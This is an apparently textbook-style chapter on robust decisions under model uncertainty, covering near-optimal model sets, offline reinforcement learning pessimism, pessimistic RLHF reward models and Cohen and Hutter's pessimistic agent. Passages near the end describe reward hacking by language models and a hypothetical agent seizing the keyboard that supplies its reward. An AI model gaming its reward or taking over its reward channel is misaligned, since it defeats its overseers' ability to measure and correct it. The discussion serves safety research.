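Distributionally robust optimisation protects against a set of probability distributions instead of a set of models or outcomes. The cost of this protection has a simple approximate formula. Suppose an order would have cost z₁, …, zₙ on n comparable past days. The ordinary estimate of its expected cost gives each day a weight of 1/n. A cautious shop lets the weights pᵢ vary, as long as they add up to 1 and

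(1/n) × Σ ½(npᵢ − 1)² ≤ ρ/n

where ρ sets the size of the set. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, show that the highest average cost is then about

mean cost + √(2ρ × variance of cost / n)

If each weight is 1/n + uᵢ, the uᵢ sum to zero and their squares sum to at most 2ρ/n². The change in average cost is then Σ uᵢ(zᵢ − z̄), where z̄ is the mean cost. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(2ρ × variance/n), with equality when each uᵢ is proportional to zᵢ − z̄. The worst distribution therefore shifts weight from low-cost days to high-cost ones.

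Weights can't be negative, so the formula is exact only if it doesn't require a negative weight on any low-cost day. Duchi and Namkoong prove that, for costs that span a range of M, the formula overstates the true worst case by at most 2Mρ/n. With enough records and enough variance, it is exact with high probability.

For example, suppose an order cost 32 on average over 20 comparable days, with a standard deviation of 31. With ρ = 1.35, the worst-case average is 32 + 11.4 = 43.4. A day that cost nothing loses 38% of its weight, and a day that cost 100 gains 81%. With 2,000 such days, the worst case would add only 1.1 to the average.

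*Statistics of Robust Optimization* (Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong, 2016) proves the expansion for a family of distance measures. It scales ρ differently, so the factor of 2 disappears. For a single decision, the proof requires costs with finite variance, and the records may depend on each other over time if the process is stable. For all decisions at once, it assumes independent records, a closed and bounded set of decisions, and costs that do not change too fast as the decision changes. The error then shrinks faster than 1/√n. If the best decision is also unique, setting ρ = 1.35, as above, makes the lowest worst-case average an upper limit on the best achievable expected cost, with confidence that approaches 95% as records accumulate.

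The protected order has the lowest sum of mean cost and penalty. Where the expansion is exact, its mean cost on the records can therefore exceed the ordinary order's by at most √(2ρ/n) times the reduction in standard deviation. If switching to the protected order reduces the standard deviation from 31 to 25, the mean cost rises by at most 2.2 with 20 days of records and 0.22 with 2,000.

This kind of protection reweights the recorded days but adds no new ones. If the shop has never traded at 35 °C, it cannot learn from reweighting what would happen at that temperature, so it still needs a set of lines to extrapolate.

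### Where needless caution comes from

Some of the added caution gives no useful protection. The most common waste comes from choosing a separate worst-case model for each prediction. Suppose the shop must agree on a total quantity of a storable product for the next ten days, five at 15 °C and five at 25 °C. The fitted line predicts 5 × 80 + 5 × 120 = 1,000 units. With ε = 20, each day's prediction can be off by √(20 × 2) = 6.32 units, and adding ten of these errors gives ±63.2 units.

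But no single line in the set is that far off on every day. As with the warehouse's two branches, errors in the slope cancel out of the total. Only the line's height at 20 °C matters, and that can change by √20 = 4.47 units a day, or ±44.7 over the ten days. Calculating each day separately therefore makes the range 41% wider than the models in the set allow. If all ten days were at 25 °C, the separate calculation would not widen the range, because the same line would give the highest prediction every day.

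Noise needs different treatment because it is independent from day to day. Ten separate bands of two standard deviations add up to ±400 units, but two standard deviations of the ten-day total are only ±126. The shop should use one shared line for errors in the model and calculate the noise for the ten-day total, where it partly cancels.

A hypothesis class that is too rich also raises the price of protection. Adding a squared-temperature term doubled the range at 35 °C, and it roughly doubles the regret order's price, from 7.1 to 14.5. The shop should not drop the curves just because they raise the price, but it can drop them if it has other evidence that demand does not curve, such as records from a similar shop in a hotter town.

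A loose tolerance is easier to correct. If a shop kept ε at 20 after recording 2,000 days, the price would be 7.1 when 1.4 would be enough. With 20 days of data, covering only the prediction that matters, instead of the whole line, also reduces the price from 17.3 to 13.9.

Finally, a set may be built without using the query point. *Two-Stage Data-Driven Contextual Robust Optimization* (2025), a study of energy decisions, notes that a set built without regard to current conditions covers the full span of uncertainty and often leads to overly conservative solutions. If the shop ignored temperature, it would work from a mean daily demand of 100 and a standard deviation of 28, and a band of two standard deviations would run from 43 to 157. On a 20 °C day, this is wider than the band of 60 to 140 around the fitted line, so the shop would waste money on extra protection. Tomorrow it would be unsafe,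 because the fitted line predicts demand of 160, which is above the band.

### Sets shaped by the case and the decision

The near-optimal set already adapts to the query point, but other methods learn the adaptation directly. Chenreddy and colleagues (2022, cited by Bonasera and Pisinger) build sets of outcomes that vary with the observed conditions. Chenreddy and Delage (2024) later trained the shape of an ellipsoid, rewarding both good decisions and the right coverage under each set of conditions. Their method comes with no proof that the trained sets reach that coverage, so users have to check it on test data.

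*Learning Decision-Focused Uncertainty Sets in Robust Optimization* (Wang, Van Parys and Stellato, 2023) drops the coverage requirement. It adjusts the set to improve the resulting decisions, and requires only that those decisions meet their constraints often enough. The set may need to contain only a small share of the plausible demands, because many demands would not make a given decision violate its constraints.

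One of their examples can be restated for a shop with two products whose demands are independent and normal. The shop wants a 90% chance of having enough of both. Safety stock worth one standard deviation of demand costs 1 for the cheap product and 4 for the expensive one. A standard set protects both equally, with 1.63 standard deviations of safety stock for each, at a total cost of 8.15. Holding 2.13 for the cheap product and 1.37 for the expensive one keeps the chance at 90% and costs 6.6% less.

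Wang and colleagues also prove that this training cannot help when the outcomes are normally distributed, the cost is linear in them, no other constraints are uncertain, and only the worst results matter. In that case, an ellipsoid with the true mean and covariance is already the best. Training can help when several constraints share the permitted risk, when the noise is not normal, when the user also cares about average results, or when the guarantee is an average over many conditions.

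They tested the method on a seller of two products whose demand fell as prices rose, with 2,000 simulated records in each of ten repetitions. They sized each set so that the actual cost exceeded the predicted worst case at most about 10% of the time. With neural networks, sets trained for the decision gave a lower average cost than sets fitted only to the data, both overall and over the worst tenth of outcomes. A point forecast trained for the same decision had the lowest average cost, but the actual cost exceeded the predicted cost 38% of the time, or 27% when the training also penalised bad outcomes.

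A trained set is useful only for the problem it was trained on. In two of the three cases that Wang and colleagues plot, the actual demand fell outside the trained set. This doesn't harm the seller's order, but the set would be a poor guide to how much storage to rent. A near-optimal set costs the seller more on any one decision but can be used for others.

### Collecting data where the models disagree

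Shrinking the set of models that fit the data sometimes costs less than guarding against all of them. With the shop's current 20 days of data, its prediction for 35 °C has a standard error of 14.1. One new record from a 35 °C day would reduce that to 11.5, while the same improvement would take ten more ordinary days. At 95% coverage, that one record would also cut the price of the regret order from 13.9 to 11.3.

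The gain is largest where the lines differ most. Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick (2025), in *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning*, use this idea to choose which records to label when labels are expensive. They list the near-optimal decision trees, count each tree's prediction as a vote on each unlabelled case, and request the label for the case with the most evenly split vote. Many trees express the same rule in a different order, so the researchers keep one tree for each distinct pattern of predictions. Otherwise, a rule with many equivalent trees would dominate the vote. They report accuracy improvements of up to 20% on five datasets. Accuracy is an average over cases, so someone protecting one decision should instead look for records that narrow the range for that decision.

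The shop can't make a hot day happen, but it may be able to buy records of hot days from another shop. It should check that customers there respond to heat in the same way, because if they don't, the records could narrow the range around the wrong answer.

### Abstaining when the models disagree

A system with a fallback, such as a human who can take over, can decline the difficult cases. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) describes a program that translates questions about American geography into database queries. It answers only if every model consistent with the training data gives the same translation. If the true model is in the class being considered, it is one of those consistent models, so a unanimous answer must be correct. No other method with this guarantee can answer more questions, because when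 two consistent models disagree, either could be right.

In a version where the consistent models form a convex set, the program can compare two models instead of checking them all. It picks one model inside the set and another at random from a small ball around the first. If any models in the set disagree on a question, these two will give different answers with probability 1.

Trained on 600 questions and tested on 280, the program made no mistakes, even though real language did not satisfy its assumptions. In exchange for this protection, it left some questions unanswered, giving a full translation for 59% of the test questions. The best existing system at the time answered about 91% correctly but could not guarantee any individual answer. When Khani and colleagues allowed for more errors in the training labels, more models remained in the set, so the program could answer fewer questions.

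The shop can use the same rule for a yes-or-no decision. Suppose it calls in a second assistant when average demand exceeds 110 units. With ε = 20, the lines disagree between 21.3 °C and 23.9 °C, which covers about 18% of days if temperatures are normally distributed. With ε = 77, they disagree on about 36% of days. On those days the owner would have to decide. Tomorrow is not one of them, since every line predicts more than 110 units at 35 °C. Abstaining doesn't help with the size of the order, because ordering nothing is also a decision and gives up all the profit.

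### Repairing the disagreement

An analyst can edit the models until they agree instead of accepting the disagreement. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) tests three ways to do this, and pairwise reconciliation has the largest effect. In this method, a program finds two models that disagree strongly and collects the held-out records on which one gives a clearly higher probability than the other. Since the models can't both be right about those records, the program identifies the one with the larger error there and shifts its predictions towards a mix of the actual outcomes and the average of all the models. It keeps the change only if the error falls, then moves to the next pair.

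With 25 models on each of four datasets, reconciliation reduced the disagreement rate by 90.5% to 99.8%. Accuracy changed by between −0.7% and +2.6%. A separate measure of error, based on the outcomes of similar held-out cases, improved by only 1% to 5%, because reconciliation doesn't remove bias that all the models share. Haghighat and colleagues add a correction for local bias, based on each model's errors on similar cases, and an earlier step that corrects labels the models agree are implausible.

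The repair needs care when it is used for a worst-case decision. If held-out records show that one model is wrong, correcting it adds knowledge and justifies the lower cost of protection. But moving a model towards the average of the others narrows the set without new evidence about the query point. If none of the shop's held-out days is near 35 °C, the edited lines could agree about tomorrow only because of corrections learned on milder days. The shop would then pay less but also be less protected.

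### When trusting the forecast is already robust

Under some conditions, the protection involves no loss because the cautious decision is to act on the forecast as it stands. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* for forecasts that are decision calibrated. A forecast is decision calibrated if, for each possible action, the average outcome equals the average forecast over all the cases in which the forecast recommends that action. This requires much less than full calibration, under which the forecast must be right on average at every level. For example, demand must average 120 on the days with a forecast of 120. Full calibration is very hard to achieve when the forecast covers many quantities.

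Suppose the second assistant's value rises linearly with demand. The forecast is 120 on half of the busy days and 160 on the other half, and under either forecast the shop should call the assistant. Decision calibration ensures only that demand on these days averages 140. Actual demand could match the forecasts, be 140 every day, or even be 160 on the days forecast at 120 and 120 on the days forecast at 160. The assistant's average value is the same in each case, so a shop that acts on its forecasts always gets the average value they predict. No other policy can guarantee more, because the forecasts might be exactly right, and then no policy does better than acting on them.

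The result requires a finite list of actions, a payoff that is linear in the outcome, and exact calibration. It still holds if the forecast passes further calibration tests. It does not apply directly to the shop's order, because profit stops rising with demand once the shop sells out. It would apply if the forecast gave a probability for each level of demand and the shop chose from a fixed list of order sizes, since expected profit is linear in those probabilities.

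The guarantee also holds only on average over many days, but the shop wants protection for tomorrow. Forecasts can be right on average across all the days when the recommended order is large, yet still be far too high at 35 °C. So the near-optimal set can still be useful for an unusual query point.

With weaker calibration, the robust policy becomes cautious again. If the forecast is right on average only within broad bands, the policy takes the best action for the band's average. For example, if the forecast is 160 and its band averages 145, the policy takes the best action for 145. If the forecast is right only on average over all days, the robust policy ignores it and takes the same action every day.

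Kiyani and colleagues tested a robust policy on networks trained with squared error. Such networks approximately satisfy another weak condition, that their errors are uncorrelated with their forecasts. The policy had to choose how to staff a bicycle-sharing scheme and how much to invest in housing.

| Task | Conditions | Average payoff, trusting the forecast | Average payoff, robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|
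| Bicycles | Ordinary | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bicycles | Worst case for trusting the forecast | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Housing | Ordinary | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Housing | Worst case for trusting the forecast | 0.155 | 0.166 |

The robust policy's payoff was 2.3% lower for bicycles and 4.2% lower for housing under ordinary conditions, but 4.8% and 7.1% higher in the worst case. If only these two conditions could occur, the robust policy would have the higher average payoff only if the probability of the worst case were above 37% for bicycles or 45% for housing.

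## Learning a policy from logged data

So far, each of the shop's orders has affected only one day. But if unsold goods keep overnight, or if customers who find an empty shelf stop coming, today's order changes tomorrow's situation. The shop then needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation it may face. Its policy might set an order for each combination of temperature, leftover stock and number of regular customers.

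In reinforcement learning, a computer usually learns a policy by trial and error. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) names health care, digital marketing and robotics as fields where experiments can be costly or dangerous. In offline reinforcement learning, the computer learns only from old records, without running experiments. Each record contains a state (the situation), the action someone took, the reward that followed and the next state. One approach is to fit a model that predicts the next state after each action, then search for the policy that earns the most reward according to that model.

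### Why the search picks poorly covered actions

Suppose the shop has records of 400 days at its normal price and four days for each of ten special offers. A day at the normal price actually earns 400 on average, and a day with any of the offers earns 350. If daily profit has a standard deviation of 100, the standard error is 5 for the estimate for the normal price and 50 for the estimate for each offer. The highest of the ten offer estimates averages 427. If the shop picks the option with the highest estimate, it will choose an offer 82% of the time, and will then earn an average of 50 a day less than it would at the normal price.

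Logged data often make the optimizer's curse worse. The people who produced the records avoided actions they expected to go badly, so bad actions tend to have the fewest records and the least reliable estimates. Errors can also build up over several steps, because an unfamiliar action leads to an unfamiliar state, where the model's next prediction is even less reliable.

The shop could instead subtract two standard errors from each estimate before comparing them, an approach researchers call pessimism. The normal price would then score about 390, and an offer would need an estimate above 490 to beat it, which happens in about 3% of samples.

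### The worst case over models of the environment

Uehara and Sun apply pessimism to whole policies, using a near-optimal set. They start with a class of models of the environment, measure each model's fit by its average log-likelihood on the recorded next states, and keep every model P for which

average log-likelihood of P ≥ highest average log-likelihood − ζ

Here the training loss is the negative log-likelihood and ζ is the tolerance. Let V(π, P) be the total reward that policy π can expect if P is right, where a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now, for some γ below 1. Their algorithm, constrained pessimistic policy optimisation, chooses the policy that solves

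maximum over π of [ minimum over P in the set of V(π, P) ]

This is the worst-case cost rule, stated for rewards. In another version of the algorithm, the set contains the models whose predictions are close to those of the fitted model on the recorded states and actions. This version has the same kind of guarantee.

The guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Write V(π) for a policy's true value and W(π) for its lowest value over the set. If the true model is in the set, W(π) is at most V(π) for every policy. Let π̂ be the policy that the algorithm chooses and π* any other policy we want to compare it with. Then

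V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − W(π*)] + [W(π*) − W(π̂)] + [W(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The difference W(π*) − W(π̂) cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest worst-case value of all policies. Nor can W(π̂) − V(π̂), because a worst-case value never exceeds the true one. This leaves

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − W(π*)

So the chosen policy is worse than π* by at most the difference between π*'s true value and its worst-case value. In the pricing example, the normal price is worth 400 a day and its worst case is about 390. If the true values all lie within the shop's margins, the shop's policy is at most about 10 a day worse than the normal price, however poor its estimates for the offers are.

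### Why only the comparison policy needs good data

The same calculation for a shop that trusts its fitted model gives a weaker result. If F(π) is the value of a policy under the fitted model and π̂ is now the policy with the highest such value, then

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ [V(π*) − F(π*)] + [F(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The last bracket is the fitted model's error about the policy the search picked, and the search tends to pick policies whose value the model overestimates. To keep this error small, the records must cover every policy the search might pick. Under the pessimistic rule, the corresponding term is never positive. A poorly covered policy may have a worst-case value far below its true value, but then the algorithm doesn't choose it. The shop may miss a good policy as a result, but the policy it gets still does nearly as well as any policy the records cover well.

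Many earlier guarantees did require the data to cover every policy. Uehara and Sun point out that collecting such varied data is itself very hard in large problems. Their theorem sets ζ in proportion to log(|M|/δ)/n, where |M| is the number of models in the class and n the number of records. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy then trails every comparison policy by at most a constant times

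(1 − γ)⁻² × √(C × log(|M|/δ) / n)

The factor (1 − γ)⁻² reflects how errors add up over time. It is 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99.

C measures how well the records cover the comparison policy. Each model in the class has one average squared error in the situations that arise under this policy and another in the situations in the records. C is the largest ratio of the first to the second for any model in the class. If the policy spends half its time in situations that make up 5% of the records, and the records cover the rest of its time well, C is at most 10. The shop might then need ten times as many records for the same guarantee.

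C can be finite even when no record matches the situations in which the policy acts, because data from one situation may also constrain the models' predictions in another. For models that are linear in known features, Uehara and Sun replace C with a ratio that depends only on those features. For the shop's straight lines and a policy that acts only on 35 °C days, this ratio is 10, the same factor as in the half-width of √(20 × 10) = 14.14 units.

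The theorem assumes that the true environment is in the class, a stronger assumption for a model of the whole environment than for one straight line. Its constants are also unspecified, so the shop can't use it to set a tolerance. To make the computation easier, Uehara and Sun offer a Bayesian alternative that repeatedly draws a model from the posterior distribution and improves the policy slightly under that model. It needs no explicit pessimism, but its guarantee holds only on average over the prior.

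### Improving on a reference policy

Organisations that want to learn from logged data usually have a policy in place already, such as an engineer's driving rules or a clinic's checklist for diagnosis. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take the worst case of the improvement over such a reference policy. Their method, ARMOR, solves

maximum over π of [ minimum over P in the set of V(π, P) − V(reference, P) ]

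ARMOR applies the baseline rule to policies, so the policy it learns is never worse than the reference for any tolerance large enough to include the true model. Earlier methods guaranteed only that the learned policy would match the one that collected the data, which may have been doing a different task. ARMOR's reference can be any policy the program can query, even one that takes actions missing from the data.

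Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with a row of five cells. An agent starts in the middle and receives a reward of 0.1 for reaching the left end or 1.0 for reaching the right end. All the records come from a policy that always goes left, while the reference policy always goes right. Ordinary offline methods learn to go left because the records contain nothing better. ARMOR considers models in which going right has a high reward. Under those models, a policy can do as well as the reference only by copying it, so ARMOR learns to go right.

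ARMOR would do the same if the right end gave no reward. Because the records can't rule out a reward there, it would still copy the reference policy and give up a sure reward of 0.1. It would match the reference, as guaranteed, but the reference would be a bad policy.

The practical version of ARMOR uses a neural network to model the environment. Training alternates between two steps. The first makes the model less favourable to the new policy while keeping it consistent with the data, and the second improves the policy against that model. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested ARMOR on D4RL, a standard collection of logged data for simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The table gives average scores over nine datasets for walking, running and hopping robots. In these tests, ARMOR's reference policy imitated the data.

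| Method | Models of the environment | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ATAC | None | 88.0 |
| ARMOR | One | 87.6 |
| RAMBO | Several | 83.7 |
| COMBO | Several | 82.0 |
| MOReL | Several | 72.9 |
| MOPO | Several | 42.1 |
| Imitating the data | None | 31.9 |

The scores for the other methods come from their own papers, so small differences mean little. ATAC, an earlier method, also takes the worst case relative to a reference, but it estimates the value of actions directly instead of modelling the environment. Unlike the other model-based methods, ARMOR trains only one model, which is an advantage when each model is large and takes a lot of compute to train.

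A separate test used 14 datasets and a near-expert reference that often took actions missing from the data. ARMOR was clearly better than the reference on five datasets and no worse on the other nine, though "no worse" is a lenient standard that requires only overlapping confidence intervals. But on 12 of the 14 datasets, the reference was better than the policy ARMOR had learned from the data alone, so ARMOR could not have matched the reference just by imitating the data.

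ARMOR can't improve on a reference policy that is already the best under at least one model in the set. No other policy beats it under that model, so the worst-case improvement is never above zero. This includes a policy already optimised for the fitted model, however risky it is. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that choosing a reference also means choosing a goal. Aiming for high reward and aiming for low regret lead to the same policy in live experiments, because exploration eventually shows which model is right. The two aims can lead to different policies when the records are fixed, because the uncertainty about the model may never be resolved.

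### When the goal itself is uncertain

In the examples so far, the shop knew what it wanted but was unsure what its decisions would lead to. Developers of language models often have the opposite problem, because they can see what the model writes but have no formula for how good it is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict those people's choices. They then train the language model further to favour answers with a high predicted reward.

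Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, apply pessimism to this reward. They assume that people choose between answers A and B according to

probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the true reward, and that r is a weighted sum of an answer's known features. The weights that fit the comparisons about as well as the best ones form an ellipsoid, as the shop's lines do. If φ is the average feature vector of the answers that a policy gives, the policy's worst-case reward is

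θ̂ᵀ(φ − v) − b × √((φ − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ − v))

Here θ̂ is the fitted list of weights, b sets the size of the ellipsoid, and Σ records how much the compared answers differed in each feature. Adding a small λ ensures that the inverse exists. The formula is the same as the lower end of the shop's range of predictions, except for the reference vector v. Comparisons show only differences between rewards, so without v a policy could look extremely uncertain just because the overall level of reward can't be known. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

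Collecting more comparisons doesn't always fix the ordinary method. Suppose people compare answers A and B thousands of times, but compare A with a third answer, C, only once. If A's true reward is 1 higher than C's, C wins that comparison with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. If C wins and rewards can vary freely, the method assigns C the highest reward that the class allows, however many times people compare A and B.

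Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove that this kind of failure can persist with any amount of data. They construct a problem with four actions in which a policy that maximizes the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average for every sample size n above 1, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. When they simulated the problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, the fitted reward became more accurate on the kinds of pairs that people had compared, but the policy based on it still did not perform well.

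Their formula may not work directly when the reward model is a neural network. They note that developers already use a rough form of pessimism, a penalty that keeps the trained language model close to the original one. The penalty is usually based on the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. With this penalty, answers unlike those in the data need a higher reward to be worth giving.

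### Small ensembles in place of the full set

Finding the worst neural network in a near-optimal set is usually impractical, so many methods train a few networks and use those in place of the full set. MOReL, MOPO, COMBO and RAMBO do this with models of the environment. Some methods convert uncertainty into a fixed penalty for each state and action. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts this with ARMOR's use of the worst case.

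*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three rules that earlier researchers used to combine scores from several reward models: take the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose four reward models give one answer scores of 7, 7, 6 and 7, and another answer scores of 9, 9, 9 and 3. The second answer has the higher mean, 7.5 to 6.75, but the first has the higher lowest score, 6 to 3. Under the variance rule, the second answer wins if the multiple is 0.1 and loses if it is 0.5.

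The paper proposes treating the reward as a probability distribution and deriving a single adjusted score from it, for example by distributionally robust optimisation. If the distribution is normal and the penalty for departing from it is proportional to the KL divergence, the adjusted score is again the mean minus a multiple of the variance. This provides a justification for the variance rule, but the user still has to choose the multiple.

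A small ensemble loses the guarantee because its lowest prediction can be above the true value, and the proof assumes that the worst-case value never is. Suppose the shop refits its line to five random resamples of its records and uses the lowest of the five predictions for 35 °C as its worst case. If these predictions scatter around the original line's prediction as widely as the true value does, the true value is equally likely to have any rank among the six numbers. All five predictions are therefore too high one time in six. The shop would need 19 refitted lines to reduce this to one time in 20.

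Searching over many options makes it more likely that every member of an ensemble overrates the same option. With ten rarely tried offers whose errors are independent, a five-member ensemble has an 84% chance of unanimously overrating at least one, and the search tends to pick such offers. Real ensembles may be even less reliable, since networks trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2024 paper which found that ensembles of reward models reduce but don't eliminate reward hacking, the pursuit of high scores with answers that aren't good.

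An ensemble can also be too cautious. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It derives several estimates of the reward and uses the lowest one for each answer. Like using a separate worst-case line for each day's demand, this can exaggerate the uncertainty, because the lowest values may come from different estimates. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao avoid this by using one set of weights for all questions.

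### Training one pessimistic reward model

A program can avoid ensembles by training a single reward model to be pessimistic. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that the usual KL penalty is a crude substitute for this. It can fail to stop reward hacking, yet it also rules out good policies that differ a lot from the data. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and adjusts it to solve

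minimum over r of [ reward of the best-of-n policy − reward of a reference policy + β × loss on the comparisons ]

where r measures both rewards. The best-of-n policy draws n answers from a base language model and keeps the one that r scores highest. The adjustment lowers the scores of the answers that r itself would select, compared with ordinary answers, as far as the human comparisons allow. The weight β does the job of a tolerance, and a larger β keeps the reward model closer to the best fit. When r is the judge, best-of-n with r is the best policy of its kind, so the program doesn't have to train a new policy each time the reward model changes.

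On a standard summarisation dataset, best-of-n selection beat human-written summaries 32.0% of the time with the ordinary reward model and 39.2% of the time with PET's. Xu and colleagues then trained a language model on the pessimistic reward without any KL penalty. The language model moved far from the data and still performed about as well as, or better than, leading methods, including some that take the worst case but keep a KL penalty. On a dataset of film reviews, where they knew the true reward, it scored significantly higher than the alternatives.

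These results suggest that pessimism about the reward can replace the KL penalty on such tasks. But they cover only two fairly narrow tasks, and in the best-of-n test the human summaries still won more often. Too much pessimism would also make good answers look bad, so the developer has to choose β carefully.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes applying pessimism only when the language model answers. The model generates N answers, and the method subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each answer's reward, then chooses the highest-scoring answer. This avoids retraining the language model, but the method can choose only among those N answers.

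### An agent that assumes the worst of its likely worlds

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, extend the worst-case rule to an agent that keeps learning while it acts. They want it to avoid disasters that its designers cannot describe in advance. The agent starts with a prior probability for each of many models of the world and updates them as it observes more. At each step, it lists the models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a level β, such as 95%. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models.

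An agent that plans for the worst case would rarely try anything new, so it can let a mentor, who may be a human, choose instead. To decide whether to defer, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs. The mentor acts if it would earn more in that world than the agent's worst-case value plus a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is among the agent's models, that the mentor's behaviour is among its models of the mentor, and that real rewards always exceed some small positive number. They don't assume that situations ever repeat. They prove three main results:

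- In the long run, the agent's policy earns at least as much as the mentor's.
- The probability that it asks the mentor falls towards zero.
- For any event that a computer can recognise within set limits of time and memory, a high enough β makes it unlikely that the agent will ever be the first to cause that event.

To prove the last result, take the true model of the world and change it so that all rewards are zero for ever once the event happens. As long as the event has never happened, this altered model fits everything the agent has seen exactly as well as the true one. Its probability therefore remains a fixed fraction c of the true model's probability. If β is high enough, the altered model stays on the list, and any plan that causes the event immediately has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either does something else or asks the mentor. If the true model has a prior probability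 of w, the result holds with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

The designers never have to define the disaster, but they may need a β very close to 100%. With w = 1% and c = 0.1%, a 95% guarantee requires a β of 99.99995%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the agent starts with more confidence in the true model. If that raises w to 50%, a β of 99.9975% is enough.

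The main objection is that such an agent may do too little. The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably also avoid being the first to cure a disease. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen writes that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started to act. He also says it is unclear how useful an agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust its safety. One commenter points out that the agent would not take extreme action even when circumstances were extreme.

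Cohen and Hutter reply that pessimism doesn't limit the agent to imitation. Suppose heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. They prove that the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however high β is. They also expect a 99% pessimistic agent to exploit patterns that are at least 99% certain, and they think people often miss such patterns. But the example above uses pessimism levels well above 99%, and fewer patterns are that certain. Their performance results don't establish how long the agent would take to catch up with its mentor.

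A lower β may be enough to prevent some specific dangers. Suppose operators reward an agent by typing scores on a keyboard. The agent might believe that its reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, or only on which keys someone presses. An agent that acted only on the keyboard theory might seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that considered both theories would expect this to upset the operators, so the plan would have a low worst-case value under the satisfaction theory. Cohen thinks this would take much less pessimism than the general guarantee against disasters, but he and Hutter present the argument as informal.

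The agent can also be run only with very simple classes of models. In the post, Cohen suggests approximating the list of models with an adversary that looks for a simple model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad. ARMOR later trained an adversary of this kind, and Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that ARMOR's guarantee fails if the adversary is too weak.

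## When no model in the set is right

The guarantees in earlier sections mostly assume that the right model is in the hypothesis class and that tomorrow resembles the days in the records. If either assumption is false, a loss tolerance can't make up for it, because it only limits how poorly a model can fit the shop's existing records.

### When demand stops rising

Suppose average demand rises by 4 units per degree up to 30 °C and then stays at 140, because people avoid going out when it is hotter. The shop considers only straight lines. If temperatures follow a normal distribution, 2.3% of days are hotter than 30 °C, too few to affect the fit much. Even with unlimited data, the best straight line would predict 158.5 units at 35 °C, where the true average is 140. Its mean squared error would be about 402, compared with 400 for the true curve.

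The table gives the typical range of near-optimal predictions at 35 °C, using the tolerance for 95% coverage of a single prediction.

| Days recorded | Typical range at 35 °C | Samples in which the range contains 140 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 131 to 186 | 74% |
| 200 | 150 to 167 | 1.5% |
| 2,000 | 156 to 161 | Almost none |

With 20 days of records, the range often contains the right answer only because it is so wide. As more records accumulate, it narrows around a wrong one. After 2,000 days, a shop using the worst-case cost rule would order about 156 units and expect a profit of at least 467, but it would actually earn 404.

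The shop could look for the error by checking the line's predictions on hot days. In 2,000 days of data, about 45 would be above 30 °C, and the line's predictions for those days would be too high by an average of 6 units. The standard error of that average would be about 3 units, so the shop could easily dismiss the pattern as chance. With 200 days of data, it would have only four or five hot days.

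Raising ε is a poor fix. To bring the lowest prediction down to 140 with 2,000 days of data, the shop would need an ε of 34, which is 44 times the 0.77 justified by the sample size. It could only calculate that ε if it already knew the true average demand. The larger tolerance also raises the highest prediction to 177, although demand leveling off is no reason to expect more customers. On a 20 °C day, it widens the range from about 1 unit on each side to nearly 6. The line that now predicts 140 at 35 °C is wrong almost everywhere else. For example, it predicts 126 at 30 °C, where average demand is 140. For a 40 °C day, the shop would need an ε of 85.

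Adding the missing kind of model is better. Suppose none of the shop's original 20 days was hotter than 30 °C. A line that levels off at 30 °C then has the same training loss as one that keeps rising, so if one is in the set, the other is too. With ε = 20, adding such lines extends the range at 35 °C from 145.86–174.14 to 130–174.14. With straight lines alone, reaching 130 would take an ε of 90, which would also raise the top of the range to 190. But someone has to think of levelling off before the shop can add it.

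### When conditions change

Hsu and colleagues prove that near-optimal models remain near-optimal after a small change in the distribution of inputs. They assume that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and that the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. If the KL divergence between the old and new input distributions is at most ε²/8, every model whose expected loss was within ε/2 of the lowest before the change is within ε of the lowest after it. A shift this small changes any model's expected loss by at most ε/4. A model's loss may rise by that much while the lowest loss falls by as much, so the gap between them grows by at most ε/2.

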